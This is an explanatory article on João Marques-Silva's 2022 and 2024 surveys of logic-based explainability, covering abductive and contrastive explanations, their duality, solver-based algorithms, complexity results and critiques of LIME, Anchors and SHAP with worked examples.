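# João Marques-Silva's Surveys of Logic-Based Explainability (2022 and 2024)

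## The two surveys and the history they tell

Logic-based explainability is a branch of explainable AI (XAI), which aims to help people understand why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Researchers in this branch define an explanation by a logical condition on the model, so that a proposed explanation can be proved right or wrong. João Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who helped start the field, has surveyed it twice, in the lecture notes *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) and the conference paper *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024). In both he argues that the most popular explanation tools don't guarantee correct explanations and are therefore a poor choice wherever a wrong explanation could do serious harm.

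Marques-Silva came to the subject from work on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. In 1996 he and Karem Sakallah published GRASP, an early solver of the kind now in general use. He received a 2009 CAV Award, a prize in computer-aided verification, for his contributions to fast solvers, according to the biography for his conference talk *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026). He wrote the 2022 notes at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, and the 2024 paper at the University of Lleida. At Lleida he is a research professor of ICREA, the Catalan institution for research and advanced studies.

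The 2022 notes accompany a short course at the 18th Reasoning Web Summer School. They take up pages 24 to 104 of the school's volume and cite more than 360 works. The first part is like a textbook, with definitions and algorithms illustrated by four small running examples, and the second moves faster through topics still under research. The 2024 paper is less than a third as long. It appeared in volume 15222 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, and a seminar reading list from the research group DICE gives its pages as 181 to 204. The conference, ISoLA 2024, met in Crete in late October 2024, according to the record for the proceedings' *Preface* (2025), but the volume is dated 2025, so citations may give either year. The paper was part of a track, introduced by ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues (2025) in *X-by-Construction Meets AI*, for people who build software so that its correctness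 follows from the way they construct it. Marques-Silva could assume that these readers had a working knowledge of logic and solvers, and he arranged the paper as past, present, misconceptions and future.

### Models, explanations and solvers

A classifier is a function that assigns each possible input to one of a fixed set of classes. The properties that make up an input are its features, and the feature space is the set of all combinations of their values. One running example in the 2022 notes is a toy dolphin classifier with four features: gills (yes or no), teeth (few or many), beak (yes or no) and length (3, 4 or 5). These values give 24 possible inputs. The classifier is a list of rules, tried in order. An animal with gills is not a dolphin; otherwise, one with many teeth is a dolphin; otherwise, one of length 4 is not; any other animal is a dolphin.

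An instance is one input together with the model's prediction for it, such as an animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and length 5, which the rules classify as a dolphin. A logic-based explanation for this prediction is "because it has no gills and its length is 5". Four of the 24 inputs share those two values, and all four are classified as dolphins, so the teeth and the beak make no difference here. The explanation needs both conditions, since changing the gills or the length can change the prediction.

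A person can check this by hand with 24 inputs, but a hundred yes-or-no features give 2<sup>100</sup> inputs, too many to list. Researchers therefore translate the model into constraints and run an automated reasoner on them, a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The reasoner checks whether any input keeps the fixed values but gets a different class. If none exists, the explanation is proved. SAT solvers handle constraints over true-or-false variables, SMT solvers add theories such as arithmetic, and MILP solvers work with linear inequalities over whole and real numbers.

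Marques-Silva reports that modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables, even though SAT is NP-complete and the known methods for NP-hard problems can take exponential time in the worst case. These solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind GRASP. Whenever a partial assignment of true and false leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a constraint that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. The 2024 paper adds an older example, the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but hardly ever in practice.

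The finding "hard in theory, easy in practice" applies only to particular families of models. Elsewhere in the 2022 notes, Marques-Silva concedes that the existing algorithms were not efficient in practice for large neural networks and Bayesian network classifiers. Neural networks are the models most people have in mind when they ask for explanations.

The tools Marques-Silva argues against are mostly model-agnostic, meaning they query a model's outputs and ignore its internals. LIME samples inputs around the instance, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the coefficients to measure each feature's importance. SHAP gives each feature a score that approximates its Shapley value, which comes from a 1950s game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. Anchors uses sampling to find a set of features that seems sufficient to determine the prediction. Because sampling leaves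 most inputs untested, an explanation from any of these tools may have counterexamples that were never sampled. Marques-Silva's usual example is an explanation of a declined loan application that applies equally well to an approved one.

### Older roots and two teams

In both surveys, Marques-Silva traces the field back to well before machine learning took its present form. Its oldest source is abduction, which he attributes to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and which entered AI in the early 1970s. In logic-based abduction, one starts with a background theory and an observation, then looks for a small set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. When the method is used to explain a classifier, the prediction is the observation, and the hypotheses are statements such as "this animal has no gills". These hypotheses are always consistent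 with the theory because the actual input satisfies all of them. The task is therefore to find a set of hypotheses that is sufficient for the prediction but would not be if any were dropped. Such a set is called an abductive explanation.

Much of the mathematics comes from Raymond Reiter's theory of model-based diagnosis, which deals with a device whose behaviour contradicts its description. A conflict is a minimal set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the fault. For a classifier, "component working" becomes "feature keeps its actual value", and the observation is that the prediction is different. A conflict is then an abductive explanation, a minimal set of features that cannot all keep their values if the prediction is to change. A diagnosis is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can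 change the prediction when free to vary. Marques-Silva grants that the translation can look "somewhat artificial", but Reiter's result about how conflicts and diagnoses determine each other still applies.

The third root is the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. In the 2024 paper, Marques-Silva cites William Swartout's digitalis therapy adviser (1977), a program that gave explanations, and its successor XPLAIN (1983). People wrote the rules of those systems, whereas the recent work is about models learned from data.

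Two teams began that work independently. In a 2018 paper on Bayesian network classifiers, Shih, Choi and Darwiche defined an explanation as a prime implicant, a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction and from which none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They computed it by first compiling the classifier into a form that is easy to query. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva started from abduction, allowed any kind of classifier, and queried solvers directly. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), the printed text of a talk, Marques-Silva dates the two proposals to mid 2018 and early 2019 and calls the definitions equivalent. According to his 2022 notes, the experiments in these first papers raised doubts about whether the approach was practical.

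The notes include a timeline of what came next. In 2019 and 2020, researchers settled the definitions, worked out how the two kinds of explanation relate, and built the first algorithms. In 2020 and 2021, they identified models for which finding one explanation takes only polynomial time, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. In 2021 and 2022, better encodings let solvers quickly explain random forests and decision lists, which are harder to explain. Researchers also began work on other queries in those years, such as whether a given feature occurs in any explanation of an instance. In 2022, they began studying how to account for inputs that never occur in reality (Marques-Silva's example is an elephant with wings) and how to compute probabilistic explanations, which keep the prediction unchanged with at least a stated probability and can therefore be shorter.

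### From defence to attack

In 2022 Marques-Silva was still trying to persuade people to take logic-based explainability seriously, and he used the introduction of the notes to rebut three beliefs that he thought were common in machine learning. The first was that logic is no good for reasoning about learned models. He pointed to random forests, where computing a formal explanation had proved faster than computing a heuristic one. The second was that NP-hard problems are unsolvable, which he answered with solvers' record of success on such problems. The third was that some models, such as decision trees, are too simple to need explaining. He cited results showing that a path through a tree can contain any number of conditions irrelevant to the prediction.

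The 2024 survey drops the defence of logic and reduces the point about NP-hardness to a footnote. It keeps the case against "interpretable" models, and now lists trust in them as one of four misconceptions that Marques-Silva attributes to others. The other three are trust in model-agnostic tools, trust in SHAP-style scores, and the hope of certifying that a model is robust to small input changes across all inputs.

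The treatment of SHAP changed most. In the 2022 notes, Marques-Silva objected that the tool only approximates Shapley values and shares the unsoundness of other model-agnostic methods. In 2024 he objected to the scores themselves and worked through an example in which even the exact scores mislead. This is a much stronger objection because a better approximation would not resolve it.

The 2024 paper also extends the theory from classification to regression, where a model outputs a number. It treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and the older definitions then apply almost unchanged. Certification, meaning machine-checked proof that an explanation is correct, was only a suggestion in 2022 but had a first result by 2024. Explanations that hold only within a chosen distance of the instance had a short definition in 2022 and were the main hope for neural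 networks by 2024. In the acknowledgements of both surveys, Marques-Silva credits the European Research Council with providing an incentive by not funding the research.

### A founder's account beside Darwiche's

Marques-Silva helped to found the field he surveys. He is an author of 52 of the 132 works that the 2024 paper cites, counting preprints and published versions separately, while Darwiche is an author of eight. Marques-Silva's group has published a great deal, so the numbers alone do not prove a slant. But the paper covers compilation, the other team's method, in one short paragraph that ends with the method's drawbacks.

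Darwiche (2023) tells this history from the other side in *Logic for Explainable AI*, an eleven-page tutorial for a symposium on logic in computer science. He begins by defining the reason for a decision as a single formula, the "complete reason", which is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own feature values. In one example, a small decision tree classifies a patient, Lara, as having a disease. She has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. The complete reason is that she has diabetes and is either overweight or of blood type A. From this formula one can read off both the minimal sufficient conditions (diabetes and being overweight, or diabetes and blood type A) and the minimal changes that might reverse the decision.

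Darwiche then goes further with "general reasons", which may mention ranges of values. Another of his examples concerns a person aged 42 with a body mass index (BMI) of 28. The complete reason gives only the intervals that these two values fall into. The general reason is more informative because it covers anyone who is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

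Darwiche and Marques-Silva mostly agree on the facts. Darwiche credits the 2018 paper with the basic notion and mentions "abductive explanation" as another name for it. Their aims differ. Darwiche wants one formula from which every answer follows, which requires a logical description of each class and, for many models, compiling them. Marques-Silva wants individual explanations from solver calls, and a map of which models allow them and how much computation they take. He is also much more critical of heuristic tools; Darwiche mentions neither LIME nor SHAP in his abstract or introduction. Their one apparent contradiction is about contrastive explanations. Marques-Silva writes in the 2022 notes that these are not prime implicates (the strongest "at least one of these must hold" consequences of a formula), while Darwiche shows that they are. Both are right, because Marques-Silva means prime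 implicates of the classifier's own function and Darwiche means prime implicates of the complete reason.

Marques-Silva's 2026 talk to the SAT community shows some rivalry over credit. He remarks that "abductive explanation" has become the more widely used term and says that, as far as he knows, the first explanations with conditions other than "feature equals value" came from a 2021 paper he co-authored. Darwiche treats his own general reasons as a recent development.

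The talk still contrasts rigorous methods with unreliable ones, and it now describes proposals to use interpretable models instead as "largely discredited". Its wording about non-symbolic methods is a little softer. The abstract for VCLA's 2025 *World Logic Day Lecture* in Vienna said that these methods "invariably will produce erroneous results", while the 2026 abstract says that they "can" produce them.

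The main change in the 2024 survey is that Marques-Silva adapts his opponents' methods to logic. He now attributes SHAP's faults to the particular game it uses with Shapley values, rather than to the values themselves, and describes a replacement that scores features with a game defined by logic. He also accepts model-agnostic explanations if they meet a logical definition relative to a sample of the model's behaviour, though he adds that these have drawbacks of their own. He acknowledges two weaknesses in the logic-based approach as well. Publicly available logic-based explainers have contained bugs, and he sees "no observable improvements" since the first experiments in 2019 on explanations of neural networks that hold across the whole feature space.

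## What a logic-based explanation is and how one is computed

The definitions have barely changed since 2019, and a tree with five yes-or-no features is enough to illustrate them. Marques-Silva takes such a tree in the 2022 notes from earlier work on a dataset of tic-tac-toe boards. Each feature records whether a cross occupies one square: the centre (x<sub>1</sub>), top left (x<sub>2</sub>), bottom right (x<sub>3</sub>), bottom left (x<sub>4</sub>) or top right (x<sub>5</sub>). A value of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The tree makes its prediction, also 1 or 0, as follows:

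- If x<sub>1</sub> = 1, it predicts 1.
- If x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, it looks at x<sub>3</sub>. If x<sub>3</sub> = 0, it predicts 0. If x<sub>3</sub> = 1, it predicts 1 when x<sub>4</sub> = 1 and otherwise predicts the value of x<sub>5</sub>.
- If x<sub>1</sub> = 0 and x<sub>2</sub> = 1, it predicts 1 when x<sub>4</sub> = 1 and otherwise predicts the value of x<sub>5</sub>.

The input to explain is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), a board with crosses in the two right-hand corners and none in the other three squares. The tree predicts 1 for this input.

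### "Why?" and "why not?"

Write v for the input, κ for the function that the classifier computes, c = κ(v) for the prediction and 𝔽 for the feature space. A set of features S is a weak abductive explanation (weak AXp) if

∀x ∈ 𝔽. [ ⋀<sub>i ∈ S</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub>) ] → κ(x) = c

In words: for all inputs that agree with v on S, the prediction is c. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak one none of whose proper subsets guarantees the prediction:

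AXp(S) := WeakAXp(S) ∧ ∀S′ ⊊ S. ¬WeakAXp(S′)

In the example, {3, 5} is an AXp. The tree predicts 1 for all eight inputs with x<sub>3</sub> = 1 and x<sub>5</sub> = 1. Neither feature can be dropped, because the tree predicts 0 for both (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). So the explanation for the prediction 1 is that there are crosses in both right-hand corners, although the tree tests all five squares to reach it.

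A contrastive explanation (CXp) answers "why not something else?" or, more practically, "what would have to change?". A set T is a weak CXp if

∃x ∈ 𝔽. [ ⋀<sub>i ∉ T</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub>) ] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c

In words: some input that agrees with v on every feature outside T gets a different prediction. Minimality works as before:

CXp(T) := WeakCXp(T) ∧ ∀T′ ⊊ T. ¬WeakCXp(T′)

The example has two CXps, {3} and {5}, since removing the cross from either right-hand corner turns the prediction to 0.

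"Minimal" here means that no feature can be left out, so a minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. If the centre also has a cross, the input becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). The tree still predicts 1, but there are now two AXps, {1} and {3, 5}. Both are correct explanations of the prediction, though they differ in size and share no features. The CXps are now {1, 3} and {1, 5}.

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp, and necessary if it occurs in all of them. On the first board, features 3 and 5 are both relevant and necessary. On the second, features 1, 3 and 5 are relevant and none is necessary. Marques-Silva suggests looking for bias by testing whether a sensitive feature is relevant. Finding one AXp without the feature doesn't show that it's irrelevant, since it may occur in another.

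He also describes using AXps to check models before anyone relies on them. A published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis has a path for which one explanation includes no symptoms. The tree predicts the disease for any patient over five who lives in a rural area.

### Models that output a number

To cover regression, Marques-Silva replaces "the prediction is c" with a similarity predicate σ in the 2024 survey. For a classifier, σ(x) means κ(x) = κ(v), which gives back the definitions above. For a regression function ρ,

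σ(x) := |ρ(x) − ρ(v)| ≤ δ

where δ is the user's tolerance. A weak AXp then keeps the output within δ of the original, and a weak CXp can move it further away.

The choice of the tolerance δ matters more than the survey's example suggests. The example is a small regression tree with x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> in {0, 1} and x<sub>3</sub> in {0, 1, 2}. Its output is 1/2 whenever x<sub>1</sub> = 1. When x<sub>1</sub> = 0, the output is 0 if x<sub>3</sub> is 0 or 2, and either 9/4 or 9/2 if x<sub>3</sub> = 1. For the input (1, 1, 2), with output 1/2, Marques-Silva sets δ = 1/2 and reports {1} as the only AXp and the only CXp. This is right for any δ below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, however, outputs of 0 and 1/2 count as similar under his formula, so fixing x<sub>3</sub> = 2 is also sufficient. The AXps are then {1} and {3}, and the only CXp is {1, 3}. The error doesn't affect the theory, but the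 example shows that a tiny change in δ, which the user chooses, can make feature 3 relevant.

### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element stops it from being a hitting set. The duality theorem, which builds on Reiter's work on diagnosis, states that the AXps of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa.

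On the first board, the CXps are {3} and {5}. A set that hits both must contain 3 and 5, so the only minimal hitting set is {3, 5}, which is the AXp. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {3, 5} are {3} and {5}, the two CXps. On the second board, the CXps are {1, 3} and {1, 5}. Their minimal hitting sets are {1} and {3, 5}, which are the board's two AXps.

The idea of the proof is to fix a set S of features and let the others vary. If S contains no feature of some CXp, all the features of that CXp can vary, so the prediction can change. If S contains at least one feature of every CXp, the features that vary don't include a whole CXp, so they can't change the prediction. As a result, a feature occurs in some AXp exactly when it occurs in some CXp, so "relevant" means the same thing for both kinds of explanation.

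### Finding one explanation

An automated reasoner tests a set S of features by using an encoding of the model to search for an input x with x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for every feature i in S and κ(x) ≠ c. Any such input is a counterexample; if none exists, S is a weak AXp.

The deletion algorithm repeats this test. It starts from a set that is known to be sufficient, and the set of all features always is. It then frees one feature at a time and asks whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the feature goes back into the set for good. If it can't, the feature stays out. This is the run that the 2022 notes give for the first board, starting from {3, 4, 5}:

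| Fixed features | Feature to free | Can the prediction change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 5} | 3 | Yes, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) gets 0 | Keep 3 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 4 | No | Drop 4 |
| {3, 5} | 5 | Yes, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) gets 0 | Keep 5 |

The result is {3, 5}. A run for a CXp instead starts with a set of free features that can change the prediction and tries to fix them one by one. From {3, 4, 5} it fixes feature 3, then feature 4, and ends with {5}.

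One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone: adding features to a weak AXp always gives another weak AXp. Feature 3 had to stay when 4 and 5 were still fixed, so it must also stay after the algorithm drops 4, because the same counterexample still applies when fewer features are fixed. For the same reason, one can check that a set of k features is minimal by removing each feature in turn, which takes k tests instead of one for each of its 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 proper subsets. Probabilistic explanations lack this monotonicity, as Marques-Silva points out in his 2026 talk, and that is one reason they are harder to compute.

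The explanation the algorithm finds can depend on the order in which it tries the features. On the second board, going from feature 1 to feature 5 gives {3, 5}, while going from 5 to 1 gives {1}. Finding a smallest AXp requires another method, and the notes describe one based on duality. The program proposes a smallest set of features that hits every counterexample found so far, meaning that for each counterexample, the set includes at least one feature on which it differs from v. The reasoner then tests whether the set is sufficient. If it isn't, the test yields a new counterexample that the next proposal must also hit. The first proposal to pass is a smallest AXp, because any sufficient set has to hit all of those counterexamples too.

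SAT researchers had long used these methods to find the cause of a contradiction in a large set of constraints. They divide the constraints into hard ones, which must be kept, and soft ones, which can be removed. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones but would stop doing so if it lost any member. For a prediction c on input v, the hard constraints are the encoded model and κ(x) ≠ c, and there is one soft constraint x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> for each feature. Together these constraints are contradictory, since the model does predict c for v. The MUSes are then exactly the AXps, and the CXps are the minimal correction subsets, the minimal sets of soft constraints whose removal makes the rest consistent. Any existing program for extracting MUSes can therefore compute an AXp, given a suitable encoding of the model.

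### Listing all of them

A person who finds the first explanation unhelpful may ask for another. Listing CXps is fairly simple, but the obvious way to list AXps is to find all the CXps first and then compute their minimal hitting sets. There can be exponentially many CXps, so the program might never reach the first AXp. The usual solution adapts MARCO, an algorithm for listing MUSes, and finds both kinds of explanation as it runs.

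A SAT solver proposes which features to free. If freeing them can change the prediction, the program shrinks them to a CXp and forbids any later proposal that frees all of its features. If the prediction can't change, the program shrinks the fixed features to an AXp and requires every later proposal to free at least one of them. The notes give a run for the first board:

1. The solver frees all five features. The prediction can change, and the program finds the CXp {3}. From now on feature 3 must stay fixed.
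2. The solver frees everything except 3. The prediction can still change, which gives the CXp {5}, so 5 must stay fixed too.
3. The solver frees 1, 2 and 4. The prediction can't change, and the program reports the AXp {3, 5}. Later proposals must free 3 or 5.

No proposal meets all three requirements, so the list is complete. The number of explanations can be exponential, so listing them all can take exponential time. But for models where finding one explanation takes polynomial time, each further explanation needs only one more call to the SAT solver.

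### Which models allow it

How hard all this is depends on the model. The surveys describe the following situation for finding a single explanation:

| Model | Difficulty | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Polynomial time | Hitting sets over the tree's paths |
| Naive Bayes classifiers | Polynomial time | Dedicated algorithm |
| Monotonic classifiers | Polynomial time | Comparing two predictions per feature |
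| Decision lists | Hard in theory, fast in practice | SAT |
| Random forests | Hard in theory, fast in practice | SAT |
| Boosted trees | Hard in theory, fast in practice | SMT, later MaxSAT |
| Bayesian network classifiers | Hard, with trouble scaling | Compilation |
| Neural networks | Hard, with trouble scaling | SMT or MILP |

For decision trees, one can compute explanations by hand. Three paths in the tic-tac-toe tree lead to the prediction 0. The first board contradicts one of them only at feature 3, another only at feature 5, and the last at features 2 and 5. An explanation must rule out all three paths, so it must include at least one feature from each of the sets {3}, {5} and {2, 5}. The minimal set that does so is {3, 5}. The set {2, 5} is not a CXp because it contains the smaller set {5}, so the complete list of CXps is {3} and {5}. A tree can't have more paths than nodes, so this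 method is fast even for large trees.

In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class, so an explanation can be computed without a solver by testing features at their lowest and highest values. The notes use a grading rule as an example. A student's score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) marks, all out of 10, and a score of 9 or more earns an A. A student with 10, 10 and 5 for quiz, exam and homework, and 0 for the project, scores 9.5. The lowest and highest homework marks both give an A, so every mark in between does too, and homework can be left out of the explanation. So can the project mark. A quiz mark of 0 would lower the grade to C and an exam mark of 0 would lower it to E, so the explanation is "10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam".

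A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, proved that deciding whether a given set of conditions is an AXp of a forest is D<sup>P</sup>-complete. Problems in D<sup>P</sup> combine an NP question with a coNP question. Here the coNP part is to show that the set is sufficient, and the NP part is to find, for each condition, a counterexample that becomes possible when that condition is dropped.

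Their proof starts from a formula of the form "t<sub>1</sub> or t<sub>2</sub> or … or t<sub>n</sub>", where each term is a conjunction of conditions. They build one tree per term, which votes 1 exactly when the term is true, and add n − 1 trees that always vote 1. Class 1 then wins the vote exactly when at least one term is true. Explaining the forest is therefore as hard as finding a prime implicant of the formula. That problem is known to be D<sup>P</sup>-complete, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely.

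The same paper contains the best evidence in this group that explanations can be hard to compute in theory but easy in practice. Earlier work on boosted trees had needed solvers that handle arithmetic. Izza and Marques-Silva noticed that a forest only compares a numerical feature with a finite list of thresholds, so it is enough to know which interval between thresholds the value falls in. True-or-false variables can express that, and standard encodings can count the votes, so a SAT solver can handle the whole problem.

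They tested the method on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8, with total node counts from under 1,000 to more than 44,000. On a dual-core laptop, the average time per explanation was under one second for all but three datasets, and the slowest of those averaged 2.78 seconds. Their program was faster than Anchors on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and on average Anchors took about 14 times as long. Anchors did best on datasets with many classes, and in its two best datasets it was faster on about a third of the instances.

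These results are limited because the comparison with Anchors covers only speed, as Izza and Marques-Silva acknowledge, and 64 features is not many. They also had to modify scikit-learn, the Python library they used for training, because its forests predict from the trees' probability estimates, whereas their encoding needs a majority vote. The timings therefore don't apply directly to scikit-learn's default forests. Marques-Silva notes that a purely propositional encoding isn't available for ways of choosing the class other than majority vote.

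The results also suggest how long the explanations are. For a dataset of sonar readings with 60 features, the program made 60 solver calls per explanation on average, and the solver found a counterexample in 36 of them. If the program used plain deletion, as one call per feature suggests, each counterexample meant that a feature had to stay in the explanation. A typical explanation would then fix 36 of the 60 features. It would be provably correct and take a fraction of a second to compute, but few people could understand it.

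Boosted trees add up numerical scores instead of votes. Researchers first explained them with SMT solvers and then, more efficiently, with MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many soft constraints as possible. Marques-Silva reports in his notes that both kinds of tree ensemble can be explained at commonly deployed sizes.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be harder still. It takes polynomial time for decision trees, but for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks it is hard for Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>, a class believed to contain harder problems than NP. It is hard because an algorithm must find a set of features and also prove something about every input that has the same values for those features. One practical approach starts with a rough approximation of the problem and refines it whenever a SAT solver finds a mistake. According to Marques-Silva, for random forests this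 is orders of magnitude faster than giving the full problem to a solver for quantified formulas.

### Compiling the model first

Darwiche's team used compilation, in which a program first translates the classifier into a structure such as a decision diagram. This translation takes most of the effort, so compilation is attractive when there will be many questions about the same model.

The drawback is that, in the worst case, the compiled structure is exponentially larger than the classifier. Marques-Silva writes in the 2022 notes that this worst case is common, and that most of the work up to then dealt only with yes-or-no features and two classes. In 2024 he still considered the size and complexity of the models a major obstacle. His objection is that the structure is hard to build; the explanations it produces are as rigorous as his own. Researchers continue to work on the approach, and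 *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses it for random forests.

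## The dispute over heuristic explanations and readable models

Marques-Silva objects to compilation because of the computing resources it requires, but he disagrees with the rest of explainable AI about what counts as a correct explanation. He criticizes both the model-agnostic tools LIME, SHAP and Anchors and the proposal to use models that people can read, such as small decision trees, instead of such tools.

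### What the other schools promise

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. They reasoned that an explanation simple enough for people to understand can't be faithful to a complex model everywhere, so they aimed for faithfulness near the instance being explained. In 2018 they published Anchors, which returns a rule with a stated precision, such as 95%. If one randomly alters the input while keeping the conditions in the rule, the model should give the same prediction at least that often. They didn't promise that the rule would hold for every possible input.

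Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, wanted a principled way to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The Shapley value is the only division that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output. SHAP is now so common that some researchers defend it by its record. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote one such defence, which points to discoveries made with SHAP and to more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and that researchers should reassess the most important conclusions based on SHAP.

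Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, shares Marques-Silva's distrust of heuristic explanations. In a 2019 article she argued that an explanation of a black-box model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. For high-stakes decisions she recommended models simple enough to be their own explanations, and argued that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her argument against explaining black boxes doesn't apply to logic-based explanations, because an abductive explanation (AXp) covers only part of the feature space and always matches the model there.

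### Checking LIME and Anchors against the model

A solver can check an explanation from any tool once someone has encoded the model. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees. In their introductory example, a small animal classifier labels a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins, but a toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. Their program repaired the explanation to six conditions that together guarantee the prediction "reptile": no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

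For the main experiment, they trained models on five public datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class, and ran LIME and Anchors on every distinct instance. They then used the SMT solver Z3 to search for an input that matched the explanation but got a different prediction. If the solver found one, they called the explanation optimistic. If it found none but the explanation had an unnecessary condition, they called the explanation pessimistic. They called the remaining explanations, which are AXps, realistic.

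| Dataset | Instances | LIME optimistic | Anchors optimistic | LIME realistic | Anchors realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

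On four of the five datasets, most explanations from both tools had counterexamples. On the exception, lending, very short explanations are enough. The average Anchors explanation there had 1.3 conditions before repair or refinement and 1.4 after. On the German credit data, the average rose from 2.2 conditions to 9.0, out of 21 features. Even when the program searched for the smallest correct explanations, they averaged 6.3 conditions. Anchors explanations on that dataset were therefore short largely because they left out conditions needed for the guarantee.

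The test is harsh on both tools. LIME produces weights, with no guarantee that any set of features is sufficient. To get a set from it, the researchers asked for as many features as their own program had needed. An Anchors rule fails if there is a single counterexample anywhere in the feature space, even if the rule holds for 99.9% of matching inputs. Ignatiev and colleagues write that it's "not surprising" for local explanations to fail globally. Their figures show that an Anchors rule can't be read as a guarantee, but they don't show whether the tool achieves its promised 95% precision.

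In another 2019 paper, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how badly Anchors explanations fail by counting their counterexamples. They encoded the model and an explanation as a logical formula and used a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. Marques-Silva cites their work as evidence for the more serious charge that the explanations are not just unsound but "far from a sound result". However, a plain count gives every combination of values the same weight, including combinations that never occur. Anchors estimates precision on altered versions of the input, so a rule can have high estimated precision and still have many counterexamples.

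The audit also undermines a claim in the 2022 notes. Other researchers had described a "disagreement problem", in which different tools explain the same prediction differently. Marques-Silva answered that such differences "just represent different AXp's". A prediction can have several AXps, but his answer works only if each tool has returned one. According to the table, LIME and Anchors could both have returned an AXp for the same instance at most 17.9% of the time on the adult data, 7.5% on Compas, 0.2% on recidivism and 0.1% on the German data. His answer could cover most cases only on the lending data. On the other datasets, when the two tools disagree, at least one of them has usually returned something other than an AXp.

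### Exact SHAP scores on a small tree

To show that even exact SHAP scores can mislead, Marques-Silva's 2024 survey reuses the regression tree and the input (1, 1, 2) from the discussion of tolerances. The tree outputs 1/2 if x<sub>1</sub> = 1. Otherwise, it outputs 0 if x<sub>3</sub> ≠ 1. If x<sub>3</sub> = 1, it outputs 9/2 for x<sub>2</sub> = 0 and 9/4 for x<sub>2</sub> = 1.

For a set S of features, let E(S) be the average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 1, 2) on S, with every input equally likely. The SHAP score of feature i among n features is

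Sc(i) = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ E(S ∪ {i}) − E(S) ]

where F is the set of all features. In other words, one fixes the features one at a time, notes how much the average output moves when feature i's turn comes, and averages this over all possible orders. For feature 1 the calculation is:

| Features already fixed | Average before | Average after fixing x<sub>1</sub> = 1 | Change | Weight |
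|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13/16 | 1/2 | −5/16 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel, so feature 1 scores 0. The same calculation gives −0.0625 for feature 2 and −0.25 for feature 3. Yet x<sub>1</sub> = 1 guarantees the output whatever values the other two features take, and feature 1 is the only relevant feature at any tolerance below 1/2.

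At the survey's own tolerance of exactly 1/2, feature 3 is also relevant and should have a non-zero score, which slightly weakens the example. But feature 1 is still relevant despite its score of 0, and feature 2 is still irrelevant despite its non-zero score.

Feature 1's score of exactly zero also depends on the particular numbers chosen. If the output 9/2 were 5 instead, feature 1 would score about −0.014. But features 2 and 3 would score about −0.08 and −0.26, so a user who ranked the features by the size of their scores would still put feature 1, the only relevant one, last.

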